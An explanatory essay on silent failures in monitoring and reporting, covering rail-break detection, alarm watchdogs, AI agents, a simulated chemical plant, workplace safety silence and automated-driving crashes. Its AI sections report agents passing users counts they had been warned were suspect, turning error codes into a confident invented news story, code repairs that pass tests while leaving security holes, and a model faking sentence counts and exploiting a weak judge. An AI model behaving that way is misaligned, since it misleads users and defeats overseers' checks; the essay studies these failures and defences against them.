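Adif has recorded 44 complete rail breaks on the high-speed network since 2017. Track circuits detected 18 of them, infrastructure staff found 17 and train drivers reported nine. A circuit capable of detecting a break should do so almost immediately, so the circuits probably missed most of the other 26. These figures don't show how long each break lasted. Europa Press' *Los investigadores aseguran que el bache detectado en la vía de Adamuz* gives a different AITAT count of 47 breaks over ten years, perhaps because it covers a different period.

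Some of this account may change. In April, Adif's president told the Senate it was "not proven" that a broken rail had caused the accident, according to Diario Córdoba's *Un nuevo informe de CIAF* (2026). AITAT has since determined that the derailment followed a complete break in the rail but does not yet know why the rail broke, and laboratories still have to analyse the samples.

Three court-appointed experts are considering a badly made weld, sinking ground and the extra load from a 6.4-millimetre dip in the track as possible causes of the Adamuz derailment. La Voz de Galicia's *Los investigadores de Adamuz alertan al juzgado del riesgo de otra tragedia* (2026) reports that they expect more information, which could change their views. Europa Press reports that track measurements found the dip in September 2025. Staff corrected it, but it reappeared in October and had grown by November,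 and nobody measured it again before the accident.

### Heartbeats, watchdogs and the age of data

Engineers can detect a stopped monitor with a heartbeat, a signal that the monitor sends at regular intervals. A separate device raises an alarm if the signal stops. Suppose a monitor sends a heartbeat every ten seconds and one in 1,000 gets lost. If the device raised an alarm after a single missed heartbeat, it would give almost nine false alarms a day. If it waited for three missed heartbeats in a row, it would give only about one false alarm in 300 years, assuming the losses were independent, and would still detect a stopped monitor within about 30 seconds. Real network faults often block several messages in a row, so false alarms would be more frequent in practice.

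The heartbeat must stop when the function that people rely on stops. FirstEnergy's server seemed to have restarted successfully because its processes were running, and a heartbeat that showed only that they were running would have continued while the alarms were frozen. A better check would send a harmless test event through the alarm program every minute and confirm that the resulting alarm reached the operators' screens. This would have exposed the failure within a minute or two, about 50 minutes before the Harding-Chamberlin line disconnected.

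A watchdog is a timer that a program must keep resetting. If the program stalls, the timer runs out and the watchdog sounds an alarm or restarts the program. The watchdog should run on separate equipment with its own power supply, so that one fault can't stop both it and the program. The program also needs a test after an automatic restart, as FirstEnergy's experience at 3:08 shows. The watchdog may also fail, which is a reason to keep it simple. One inexpensive precaution is a lamp that stays lit only while the test signals arrive, since it would also go dark if the lamp or the watchdog failed.

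A display can show when the sensor took each measurement and grey out values that are too old. This would have distinguished FirstEnergy's frozen charts from a steady grid. The display has to use the time of the measurement, because a computer may redraw an old value every second and make it look new. But time stamps would not have revealed that the alarm program had stopped, because most of the measurements were still current. The alarm list needs to show separately when the program last processed an event, and the artificial test event can supply that time.

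At Adamuz the equipment was apparently working, so none of these measures would have helped. The operators there needed a better test for broken rails and a way to send the result to someone who could stop the next train.

### Alerts on change and the false-alarm trade-off

A higher fixed threshold might have detected the break at Adamuz. With a threshold of 1.8 volts, for instance, the section would have appeared occupied after the voltage fell to 1.540 volts. But a healthy circuit whose voltage dipped below 1.8 volts in wet weather would also have appeared occupied and stopped trains.

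Software could instead compare the voltage before and after each train and raise an alert if it had dropped too far. In a made-up example, a railway has 1,000 circuits and 50 trains pass over each one every day, giving 50,000 comparisons a day. On intact track, the difference between the two readings is normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1 volts. The table shows the results for four alert limits, including how likely each is to detect a break that lowers the voltage by 0.35 volts.

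| Drop that triggers an alert | False alerts | Chance of detecting the break |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 volts | One in 70 days | 7% |
| 0.4 volts | 1.6 a day | 31% |
| 0.3 volts | 67 a day | 69% |
| 0.2 volts | 1,140 a day | 93% |

The 0.64-volt drop at Adamuz would probably have triggered an alert at any of these limits. Smaller drops are harder to detect. Lowering the limit from 0.4 to 0.3 volts more than doubles the chance of detecting the break in the example but produces over 40 times as many false alerts. If staff held a train for ten minutes after each false alert, the delays would total about 11 hours a day.

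Broken rails are also rare. Spain's high-speed network has recorded about four or five a year since 2017. If the railway in the example had the same number, a limit of 0.4 volts would produce about 580 false alerts a year, so fewer than one alert in 100 would be real even if the software detected every break. At 0.3 volts, about one alert in 5,500 would be real. Staff who checked hundreds of these alerts without finding a broken rail could easily start treating them the way the Metro treated its track-circuit alarms.

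Better measurements can improve detection and reduce false alarms. If the software averaged four independent readings before the train and four after it, the standard deviation would halve to 0.05 volts. A limit of 0.2 volts would then give 1.6 false alerts a day, the same as the 0.4-volt limit without averaging, but would detect the 0.35-volt drop more than 99 per cent of the time. Averaging doesn't remove the effect of slow disturbances such as rain, but comparing the circuit with its neighbour may, as it did in the Adamuz investigation.

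An alert triggered by a voltage change also has to stay on until someone inspects the track. The voltage at Adamuz fell once and then remained steady, so a comparison after the next train would have shown no further drop. Waiting to confirm the drop with a reading after another train would reduce false alerts but send that train over the broken rail.

AITAT's recommendation of 28 October 2026 requires Adif's high-speed division to introduce measures that detect a complete rail break before the next train passes. Adif must first assess existing and possible future technology and determine an effective detection rate. CIAF had already acknowledged that no infallible system for immediate detection was on the market, and that the vast majority of rail breaks cause no serious incident. Adif will therefore have to decide how many false alarms it can accept and what a driver should do when an alert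 might be false.

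## Language-model agents that do not report errors

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model decides what to do next. The model receives a task and a list of tools, such as a web search, a database or a program that runs code. It writes a request to use a tool, and ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model reads before its next step. This repeats until the model writes a final answer. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, call the model the central planner, a role engineers used to give to fixed rules. The agent is adaptive because each result can change its plan, although the model's settings stay the same.

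Even with the loop, the model can lose track of what has happened. In one test by Yu and colleagues, an agent correctly calculated an average profit from a file, then repeated the calculation until it ran out of turns. They used only four tasks and models that are now old, but saw similar repetition in several of them.

FirstEnergy's operators took an empty alarm list to mean that nothing had happened. An agent can misread a tool's result in the same way, but it also writes the report that its user reads, so its error can reach the user as a fluent account of something that never happened.

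### How a malformed character became a news story

Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, documents 22 silent failures between April and June 2026 in a single system, a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends the results to its owner's phone. One nightly job used language models to look for themes in about 290 notes. It failed as follows:

1. One note contained a malformed character from a web page. The software stopped halfway through writing a request to the first model and sent an incomplete one.
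2. The receiving program rejected it with error 400, the standard code for a request that a server can't read.
3. A logging function printed the error to the channel that carried the job's results, when it should have used the separate channel for error messages.
4. The job stored the error messages as if they were findings from the notes.
5. A second model received them with an instruction to find themes that linked different fields. It wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis".
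6. The assistant sent this to its owner as a routine digest.

The crisis involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was fictional. (The real attack on its systems came in July, after Wu's study had ended.) The second model's own call worked normally, but the model received error codes instead of findings and, as instructed, found a theme in them. The most important repair was a single symbol in the code that sent log messages to the error channel.

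Wu calls this behaviour "fail-plausible" and counts four of the 22 incidents as examples. In a second, the assistant had saved an automatic alert in the chat history as an ordinary message. Thirty-six minutes later the owner asked an unrelated question, and the model replied with instructions for changing a security setting on the computer. In a third, a model read a list of research papers related to the owner's project and announced a software release that had not happened.

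Ordinary software can also produce a false report, though it would be unlikely to invent an industry crisis. In the fourth incident, a model call failed, so a fixed script filled the weekly review with leftover headings and recorded that a model had written it. This is a counterexample to Wu's belief that this class is specific to systems built on language models.

### Errors that the software loses

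Most of Wu's other incidents would be familiar to software engineers. In five, the software discarded the error or removed the cause from the error message. In one of these, an evening digest failed two days in a row because a backup supplier's free allowance had run out. The supplier's reply included the reason, but three programs passed the failure along, each keeping less of the reply, until the owner received only "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway". Eight other incidents involved either a forgotten step, such as never scheduling a finished job, or a blocked diagnostic tool. Four came from wrong assumptions about how the system would run, and one from a quirk of the operating system.

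The failures went undetected for 13 hours to 60 days, although the assistant had 4,286 automated tests and 827 further checks. For months, 67 of those checks ran an empty piece of code and passed every time. Wu reviewed 15 of the incidents and found that the checks in place at the time could not have fully prevented any of them. Wu also found that, in 13 cases, the checks added afterwards would block at least half of the failures of the same kind.

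People found about 70 per cent of the silent failures by reading the output and thinking it looked wrong. The tests caught almost none, but this comparison understates how well the tests work, because a fault that a test catches never becomes a silent failure. The study also omits any failure that was still undetected when it ended.

Wu and Claude, Anthropic's language model, ran the system together, classified the incidents without an independent check and wrote the incident reports. Claude also drafted the paper. The records are public, so other researchers can verify the counts and reclassify the causes. Because the paper covers only one system with one unusually attentive owner, Wu's five classes are more useful as a list of places to look for failures than as a guide to how often each failure happens.

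### Calls that fail without an error

In the nightly job, an error message ended up in the wrong place. Sometimes a failure produces no error message at all. An application programming interface (API) is the set of requests that a program accepts from other programs. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) tested 15 public research APIs, including large biology databases, by sending requests with plausible mistakes.

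Ten of the APIs ignored a misnamed filter and returned the count for the whole collection with a success code. One count was 691 times too large. Six of the 14 APIs that allowed the test returned fewer records than requested without indicating it, and three ignored a filter whose value contained a typo. In all, 11 of the 15 failed silently in at least one of these ways. An agent that requests the number of human samples could receive the total for all species, with nothing in the reply to indicate the error.

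The researchers chose the mistakes, so these figures don't show how often agents make them. But agents usually copy filter names from the documentation, which can be wrong. On nine real APIs, agents with accurate documentation answered 92.1 per cent of counting questions correctly. When the researchers changed one filter name in the documentation, 89.8 per cent of the answers were wrong.

In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) use "silent failure" for a code repair that passes its tests but leaves a security hole in the code. They gave 150 tasks to seven agent frameworks, all running GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and obtained 1,030 usable records. Automatic screening flagged 252 repairs, and manual review confirmed 170 of them as silent failures. The agent left out a necessary protection in 82 of these, used one that was too weak in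 36, and added a new vulnerability in 52.

One task was to repair a program that passed outside text to the operating system as a command, which let attackers run their own commands. The agent limited the length of the text and renamed some variables but kept the dangerous call. The tests passed because they used only harmless text.

The 170 failures are 16.5 per cent of the records, but this is not an estimate of how often agents leave security holes, because Bai and colleagues picked later tasks to fill gaps in their list of failure types, and screening may have missed some holes. A newer model might also perform quite differently.

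Many of the frameworks divide the work between a planner, a programmer and a reviewer, each played by the model. These frameworks produced 115 of the 170 failures, and in 87 of those a reviewer had let the flaw through. In one case the planner left out a restriction on which files a user could open, the programmer followed the plan, and the reviewer checked only that the program worked. The study counted only flaws that survived to the end, so it can't show how many the reviewers caught. Still, the results suggest that a second copy of the same model is a poor substitute for a security test.

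### Warnings that agents disregard

An agent may also receive a clear signal and not act on it. To measure this, Dip and colleagues built a test catalogue of 400 records and had agents count those that met two or three conditions. The researchers made the catalogue return wrong counts that looked normal and stayed the same on every attempt. Seven models with publicly available weights each attempted 36 tasks twice under each of six types of fault. With no protection, the models gave a wrong count in 74.0 per cent of runs.

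The researchers then added a check that could detect these faults and warned the agent when a result failed it. Wrong answers fell only to 70.1 per cent. With an earlier version of the check, the agents' stated confidence was 1.00 on sound results and 0.43 after a warning. The warning therefore had some effect on what they wrote, but they usually still reported the number.

The grading is harsh on some of these answers. An answer that gave the suspect count was still marked wrong if it added that the count had failed a check, although a careful user would then have known not to trust it. Four in ten of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. The other six are the more serious problem, because they gave the user a number that the agent had reason to doubt, without saying so.

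In *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure*, Mao (2026) studied what models write about a rare failure. Three models small enough to run on a laptop repeatedly made the same tool call, which returned an invalid result at rates between one in five and one in 10,000. In some runs the models had to explain each failure after it happened, in others they were asked at the end, and in the rest they were never asked.

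When the models had to explain every failure at once, they wrote the most at a failure rate of one in 20, about 28 words, compared with 17 to 19 words at the three lowest rates. When nobody asked, the models differed in whether they treated an identical failure as abnormal. They differed much less under the other conditions, so the difference depends on the situation as well as the model.

The original runs at the three lowest failure rates contained no failures, so Mao had to force failures in extra runs. At a rate of one in 10,000, a run of 1,000 calls has about a 90 per cent chance of containing none. The length of an explanation is also a crude measure of its value to a user. Still, the result is a reason to require a status report after each call, since some models may not provide one otherwise.

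### Training that rewards an answer

Why would a model report a number that it has just been told is suspect? Dip and colleagues point to earlier research which found that training and scoring reward guesses. Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so a model that always guesses will outscore one that admits ignorance. If each wrong answer instead costs *c* points, guessing pays only when the chance *p* of being right satisfies

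p > c / (1 + c).

With a penalty of three points for a wrong answer, the model should answer only if it is more than 75 per cent sure. Few real tasks have such a clear scoring rule, however, and too high a penalty would make the model decline to answer questions it could get right.

OpenAI has tried rewarding admissions separately (*How confessions can keep language models honest*, 2025). The model first answers the user and then, on request, writes a report called a confession. In it, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, judges whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate model scores the confession for honesty alone, and the score has no effect on the reward for the main answer. The model therefore loses no reward by admitting a violation, much as a worker under a no-fault reporting scheme isn't punished for reporting an error.

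In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labelled the sentences in its letter "(12)" and "(18)" although the counts were wrong, apparently to satisfy whatever was grading it. In its confession, the model reported that it had not met the requirement.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4 per cent of all answers. The share of violations that went unconfessed must be higher, and it depends on how often the model broke its instructions. In 1,000 answers, 44 unconfessed violations would be 5.5 per cent of the total if there were 800 violations, and 22 per cent if there were 200.

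Another experiment deliberately used a weak judge that the model could fool. During training, the model increasingly exploited the judge's mistakes in its main answers, while its confessions became more accurate. Telling the truth was apparently the easiest way to earn the confession reward. OpenAI calls the work a small-scale proof of concept and notes that confessions expose bad behaviour but don't prevent it.

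Almost all of the missed confessions occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not realised it had made a mistake. Confessions are therefore of limited use against silent tool failures. If a database silently fails to apply a filter, the agent has followed its instructions as far as it can tell, so it has nothing to confess. Confession training is better suited to the agents that received a warning and left it out of their answer, but OpenAI's published summary doesn't report a test of that case.

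*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) followed up with a closer analysis of the training and a preliminary comparison between confessions and monitoring a model's written reasoning. It likens confession to an "anonymous tip line" where the model can turn itself in, collect a reward and keep whatever it gained by misbehaving (quoted in Willison, 2026).

A commenter in *being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, a discussion on the LessWrong forum, accepts that the method probably works today but doubts that it will keep working. A confession of a specific violation is easy to check because it points to the evidence, but checking a report that everything is fine takes as much work as checking the original answer. A model that became good at predicting which false reports would pass could therefore earn the reward without being honest.

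Models can also confess to things they haven't done. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked models about four traits they hadn't been trained to have, such as inventing citations and promoting themselves. Llama-3.3-70B admitted to each trait in 7 or 8 of 40 questions, while two Qwen models did so in at most one. Some of Llama's admissions could have been accurate, since a model may occasionally invent a citation without being trained to. But if many confessions were false, staff might stop reading them, as they do with alarms that are usually wrong.

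### Warnings, permission to abstain and withheld results

Dip and colleagues also tested whether agents would act on a warning if a short instruction allowed them to reply "cannot be determined". Together, the warning and the instruction cut wrong answers from 70.1 to 18.2 per cent. The instruction had almost no effect without the warning, since the agents had no evidence of which results to doubt.

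The rate of wrong answers averaged 18.2 per cent, but ranged from zero for one open model to 59 per cent for another. The researchers therefore tried taking the decision about what to report away from the model. Their system, SilentGuard, runs in the harness, the ordinary software outside the model that carries out the agent's tool calls. If a result fails the check twice, the harness withholds the number and accepts only counts that have passed.

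The table gives the percentage of wrong answers under silent faults, with three newer OpenAI models for comparison.

| Method | Seven open models | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 74.0 | 89.4 | 62.3 | 59.0 |
| Warning | 70.1 | 11.3 | 53.9 | 63.2 |
| Warning and permission to abstain | 18.2 | 2.3 | 35.9 | 45.1 |
| Result withheld | 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1.4 |

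Sol was the worst of the three newer models without protection and the best with a warning, so a designer can't assume that a model that responds well to warnings will also detect the fault without one. Warnings also reduced the three models' correct answers on tasks with no fault, from 92.1 to 71.8 per cent, whereas withholding failed results caused no such drop. The three researchers ran the OpenAI models on the internal platform of Genentech, the biotechnology company where they work, and company policy prevents them from releasing the logs.

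The check relies on arithmetic that any correct database must satisfy. Let F be a filter with *k* conditions, F₍ₖ₋₁₎ the same filter without its last condition C, and N the count that the database returns. Then

N(F) + N(F₍ₖ₋₁₎ and not C) = N(F₍ₖ₋₁₎).

Suppose a catalogue holds 120 human samples, of which 30 are blood. A correct database returns 30 for human blood samples and 90 for human samples that are not blood, which add up to 120. A database that does not apply the blood condition returns 120 for both, which add up to 240 instead. The harness sends the two extra requests itself, so it can detect the fault without needing the right answer.

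SilentGuard usually can't supply the right answer. In 95.8 per cent of runs with silent faults, agents using it replied that the count could not be determined. How many correct answers this loses depends on how common faults are. If a quarter of 100 questions met a silent fault, unprotected open models would answer about 68 correctly and 22 wrongly. With SilentGuard they would answer about 64 correctly and 2 wrongly, and decline the rest. Losing four correct answers to avoid 20 wrong ones is a good trade for a laboratory counting samples. A control room may need an answer within minutes, so a refusal there helps only if a person is ready to take over.

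SilentGuard does much worse on faults it wasn't designed to catch. On six new types of fault, tested without a language model, it reduced wrong answers from 61.1 to 24.5 per cent, but correct answers also fell by half. Some faults satisfy the equation. For example, if the database always counts "bloodless" as "blood", the totals still add up. A variant that tried to repair bad results recovered more true counts, but it also returned 49 wrong ones marked as verified, which is worse than an unverified error because the user has been told to trust it.

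On the nine real APIs, the harness cut wrong answers from 89.8 to 21.0 per cent just by rejecting any request whose filter name was missing from the API's published list. The full system, which is far more complex, achieved 21.3 per cent. The owners of these databases could make the same improvement for every user by having the databases return an error for any filter name they don't recognise.

### A reasoning model in a simulated chemical plant

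These studies concern databases, code and personal assistants, where a wrong answer rarely injures anyone. The most favourable evidence comes from a setting closer to safety-critical work. In *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, Alhazmi (2026) put a language model in charge of handling disturbances in the simulated Tennessee Eastman chemical plant. Alhazmi works for SABIC, a Saudi chemical company, and declares no competing interests. The code and benchmark are public.

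Basic controllers held the plant's pressures, temperatures and levels at their targets. Claude Sonnet 5 supervised these controllers, and the software called it when an alarm sounded and otherwise every two hours. The model had no special training for the task. It received a summary of alarms, trends and the time left before each limit, and returned a diagnosis and one action. A run counted as a success if the plant stayed within its hard limits for 48 simulated hours without shutting down.

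The model was tested in 39 runs, consisting of 13 scenarios each repeated with three patterns of measurement noise. It succeeded in all 39, while the basic controllers alone failed in 15. Two cheaper models and a setting with less reasoning each succeeded in 37 to 39 runs. Even if all 39 runs had been independent, a perfect record would rule out only failure rates above about 7 per cent.

Alhazmi gave the model a narrow set of actions, and opening or closing a valve directly was not among them. It could:

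- change one of nine targets within fixed limits
- switch on either of two protective components that engineers had built in advance
- start one of four approved procedures, such as a staged production cut
- do nothing
- order a shutdown

A separate program, the validator, checked the size and timing of each proposal. For changes to targets or components, it also simulated the next six hours with and without the action, and rejected the action if it made a shutdown more likely or earlier. The model could then revise its proposal once.

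The validator rejected only three of the main model's proposals, none because of the simulation, and the model still succeeded in all 39 runs when Alhazmi removed the validator. The model was still restricted to a narrow set of actions in those runs, so the result does not show that it would be safe with direct control of the valves.

The comparison with basic control also exaggerates the model's advantage. Alhazmi made the baseline by switching off the two protective components in an established control scheme, then adjusted the disturbances so that the baseline would fail every time in five scenarios. The complete scheme succeeded in all 39 runs, as did a simple table of rules that switched the components on in response to alarms. The model's advantage over the table was in diagnosis. It identified the true cause in all 15 dangerous runs, while the table did so in only two. However, a run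 counted as correct if any of up to 12 diagnoses matched the true cause, and the model's final diagnoses were less accurate.

Three of the 156 runs across all models and settings ended in an automatic shutdown. One model mistook a chemical imbalance for a sticking valve, and another intervened in a disturbance that would have corrected itself. In the third run, the model started with the right diagnosis but then abandoned it. The validator had approved every action in these runs. It checked each step separately and had no information about the disturbance pushing the plant off course, so its forecast could look valid and still be wrong.

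The summary also sometimes hid a problem. In one scenario, the plant had to change the composition of its product. The model received the target and the measured value but took no action in any of the three runs, and the product ended 13.6 percentage points from its target. When Alhazmi added the difference between the two numbers to the summary, the model corrected the product every time.

The study did not compare the model with human operators, and engineers had already prepared the remedy needed for each emergency. It also added no sensor or actuator faults, so the model's instruments were reliable apart from ordinary noise. At Milford Haven, the control system showed a valve as open when it had stuck shut, and the model's 39 successes do not indicate how it would have responded to that reading.

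## Why people and companies do not report safety problems

At Milford Haven an instrument gave the operators a wrong reading, but in other accidents somebody had the right information and did not share it. Safety silence means withholding a safety concern, so it does not include people who noticed nothing. *Walking the Plank*, which describes a laboratory method for studying how people react to an artificial hazard, distinguishes people who withhold a concern from people who have none, and notes that surveys rarely do. The two groups look the same to an outsider, but encouraging staff to speak up can only help if they have noticed the problem.

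### Fear, futility, rank and doubt

People who notice a problem may keep quiet because they fear the consequences, expect nothing to change, defer to someone senior, or doubt that the problem is real. A rough model shows how these reasons combine. Suppose that a worker thinks the problem is real with probability *p* and that someone would act on a report with probability *q*. If preventing the harm is worth B to the worker and speaking up costs C, it makes sense to speak up when

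pqB > C.

Fear raises the personal harm a worker expects from speaking up (C), a sense of futility lowers the estimated chance that a report will lead to action (q), and doubt lowers the estimated chance that the concern is correct (p). A senior colleague's disagreement can do all three. A worker who puts p at one in ten and q at one in five will speak up only if the benefit of fixing the problem (B), most of which goes to others, is more than 50 times C. Few people calculate like this, but the model shows why silence is common even among people who care about safety.

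Morrison and Milliken's *Organizational silence* (2000) examines why whole workforces withhold information about problems. *Sounds of Silence*, a shorter version of the argument, traces the silence to managers. Managers dislike criticism, especially from below, and many assume that employees are self-interested, that management knows best and that agreement is healthy. They therefore seek little feedback and dismiss what they get, so employees conclude that speaking up is dangerous or useless. Rumour can exaggerate the danger. If someone objects to a plan and later misses a promotion, colleagues may connect the two even if they are unrelated.

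This would explain how silence can persist in a company that has never punished anyone for speaking up. However, Morrison and Milliken offer little data for their theory. They report that 85 per cent of the working MBA students they interviewed had at some time felt unable to raise a concern, but most people who have worked for a few years could probably say the same.

People seem to stay silent because they expect reporting to change nothing, as well as out of fear. Milliken and two colleagues interviewed 40 employees, most of whom had kept quiet about some concern. According to NYU Stern's *Research in the News*, the belief that speaking up would make no difference was their third most common reason. Nurses in *Barriers to reporting clinical errors in operating theatres and intensive care units* said they saw no corrective action after reports, and described supervisors who severely criticised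 the person responsible or turned down their requests for leave.

Fear of speaking up and the belief that it is futile may need different remedies. *A Perspective on the Role of Human Behaviors in Software Development* (Sánchez-Gordón and Akbar, 2023) summarises a meta-analysis and a six-month panel study by Sherf and colleagues. Feeling safe had more effect on how often people held back concerns, while believing they could influence events had more effect on how often they spoke up. A manager who promises not to punish anyone may therefore reduce silence without getting many useful suggestions.

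*Common Barriers to Reporting Medical Errors*, a systematic review, found that younger and less experienced nurses were less likely to report errors. They may have been afraid of their seniors, but they also had more reason to think they had misunderstood, so the effects of rank and doubt are hard to separate. The review also found that fear of consequences was a more common barrier in East Asia and the Middle East than in the United States, so results from one country may not apply in another.

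Doubt alone can stop people from reporting a problem. It seems to have stopped the Washington Metro technicians who did not report a flickering track circuit, and nothing suggests that they were afraid.

### Hospital units that recorded more errors

Amy Edmondson found that well-led hospital units had more recorded drug errors, though she had expected fewer. *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996) covers eight units in two teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators read patients' charts, visited the units daily and collected confidential written reports. They found between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per 1,000 patient days. Separately, 159 of 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists returned a survey about their units. Units whose nurse managers were rated higher for coaching tended to have more detected errors (rank correlation 0.74).

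Her explanation is that staff in these units were more willing to report errors. The number of recorded errors is the number that happened multiplied by the share that staff reported. A unit that makes 20 errors and reports 80 per cent of them records 16. A worse unit that makes 30 and reports 20 per cent records only 6, so it looks much safer.

Some of the evidence supports this. A second researcher, who had not seen the error rates or the survey, observed each unit and ranked all eight by how openly staff discussed mistakes. With one exception, his ranking closely matched the error rates. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said that her manager had made her feel "on trial". Coaching had a correlation of 0.79 with errors known only from voluntary reports, but 0.31 with errors that also appeared in the charts. One would expect this difference if coaching affected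 reporting more than it affected the errors themselves.

But with only eight units, the gap between 0.79 and 0.31 could easily be due to chance. The survey's direct measure of willingness to report correlated with the error rate at 0.55, which was not statistically significant. Edmondson acknowledges that she could not separate actual errors from detected ones. The study gives good reason to distrust a low error count, but it does not show that open units are safer.

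### Silence in surveys and cockpit recordings

Bienefeld and Grote surveyed 1,751 airline crew members for *Silence That May Kill* (2012). The crew members reported staying silent in half of the situations where they could have spoken up, mainly because of fear of damaging relationships, fear of punishment and operational pressure. First officers, who fly under a captain, and pursers, who lead the cabin crew, were silent most often. According to HuffPost, all the participants worked for one large European airline, and the researchers surveyed them online through company e-mail.

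The survey is better evidence of why crews keep quiet than of how often they do, because the figure of one half depends on what people remember and will admit. Crew members may have forgotten minor worries that came to nothing, or been reluctant to admit a lapse in a survey that reached them through their employer. Either would make silence look rarer than it was. But people easily remember a silence they later regretted, which could make it look more common.

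*Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents* (Noort, Reader and Gillespie, 2021) uses cockpit voice recorder transcripts from historic accidents, so its evidence doesn't rely on memory. In the dataset, which the researchers describe in *Cockpit voice recorder transcript data*, junior flight crew took 39 per cent of the turns in conversation, senior crew took 35 per cent, and other people took the rest. The junior crew were clearly not silent in general, although a count of turns doesn't show what they said. Noort and colleagues conclude that we cannot assume an accident happened because people didn't speak up, and that speaking up is not enough to prevent one.

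A transcript does not show whether a silent first officer was afraid to speak or had noticed nothing. The sample also contains only accidents, so it leaves out flights on which speaking up prevented one. Suppose that 1,000 flights meet a hazard and the crew speaks up on 900 of them. If 1 per cent of those 900 flights crash and 20 per cent of the other 100 do, there will be 9 crashes after a warning and 20 after silence. Someone will have spoken up before almost a third of the crashes, even though speaking up cut the risk by a factor of 20.

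Warnings also fail when colleagues do not listen. In *Safety listening*, Pandolfo (2025) analysed 412 incidents and found that when colleagues engaged with a concern, the team recovered its situation awareness and the incident was less severe. It is uncertain whether listening reduced the severity, because a crew in a severe emergency has less time to listen. FirstEnergy's operators listened poorly in 2003, when they trusted their screens over several callers.

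### Injuries missing from the records

Tahira Probst and Armando Estrada surveyed 425 workers in five relatively dangerous industries in 2010. The workers had left about two and a half accidents unreported for every one they reported to their employer. Under-reporting was worse where workers thought that the company gave safety a low priority or that supervisors enforced the rules inconsistently. The survey relied on workers' recollections, and each worker judged both the company and their own reporting, so a disgruntled worker might have exaggerated the company's faults and the number of accidents they left unreported.

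An earlier study by Probst and others, published in 2008, covered 38 companies working on a large construction site in the north-western United States. The researchers checked each company's official injury log, which US law requires, against medical claims from the site's shared insurance scheme. Companies with a poor safety climate, as measured by a survey of 1,390 employees, had left 81 per cent of the eligible injuries out of their logs, compared with 47 per cent for companies with a good one.

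In these cases the worker must have told someone, because a claim was made, but the information did not get from the company to the regulator. The comparison doesn't depend on memory, but it misses injuries for which nobody made a claim. It also covers only one site and cannot show whether a company left out an injury deliberately or through poor record-keeping.

### Reporting without punishment in aviation

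The US Aviation Safety Reporting System makes it less risky for pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew to report their own mistakes. NASA has run it since 1976 on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA can fine pilots or suspend their licences, but NASA cannot. NASA removes the names from each report and returns the identifying part of the form to the sender, who can keep it as proof that they filed a report.

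If the FAA discovers the violation another way, it may still record the violation but will normally waive the penalty. The waiver applies only if the pilot sent the report within ten days, the violation was inadvertent, and the FAA had not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. Accidents and crimes are excluded. NASA also publishes alerts and a monthly bulletin based on the reports, so people can see that someone reads them. In the earlier model, the scheme lowers C and raises q.

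The FAA's promise does not bind an airline. *Australian Flight Crews’ Trust in Voluntary Reporting Systems and Just Culture Policies* found that fear of reprisal from employers was the main reason for under-reporting among the crews it studied. Confidentiality gives some protection, but a manager may recognise an unusual event even if the report names no one.

The number of reports depends on how many events occur, how many people notice them and how many of those people write in, so it is not an accident rate or an incident rate. If reports of altitude errors double in a year, pilots may have made more errors or become more willing to report them. The waiver also biases the count, because a pilot who suspects that a controller saw the error has more to gain from filing a report than one who thinks nobody noticed. According to NASA's guidance, the count gives a minimum for how often something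 happened. This is enough to show that a hazard exists, and the written accounts may explain how it arises.

### Crash data that the car did not record or send

Carmakers don't have a scheme like this for crashes that involve automation. They must report certain crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can investigate them for defects and order a recall. For a regulator to learn from such a crash, the car has to record what happened, and the company has to find out about it and report it. Outside researchers can check the regulator's conclusions only if someone also publishes the information.

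Two Ford crashes in 2024 exposed problems with how crashes were recorded and how Ford learned of them. Both involved BlueCruise, which steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road. It is only slightly adaptive, switching from hands-free to hands-on mode if the driver accelerates past 80 mph. On 24 February, a Mustang Mach-E hit a stationary car on a motorway in San Antonio, killing the other car's driver. Eight days later, another Mach-E hit two stationary cars in Philadelphia, killing both of their drivers. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) found no braking or steering by the driver or the car before the impacts.

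The cars were travelling at about 75 and 72 mph. Ford had designed the cruise control so that, above 65 mph, it would not slow down for a vehicle its sensors had never detected moving. At long range, the sensors might mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, which would make the car brake for no reason. The owner's manual did not mention this limit. A separate emergency braking system could act at any speed above 3 mph, but only if its camera and radar together detected a hazard with high confidence. Ford told investigators that it would not expect this at night at such speeds.

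The driver was therefore the only protection, and a camera was supposed to check that the driver was paying attention. The system gave a warning after five continuous seconds of looking away from the road. In the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash, the driver looked at the central screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and after each look he glanced at the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The car covered about 550 feet in that time. His inattention was to be expected from the experiments on complacency, but each glance at the road reset the timer, so the system classed him as attentive.

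The Philadelphia driver had been drinking and was probably using her phone. When the NTSB re-created her position with a phone held at the top of the steering wheel, the system recorded that the driver was looking through the windscreen when the driver was actually looking at the phone.

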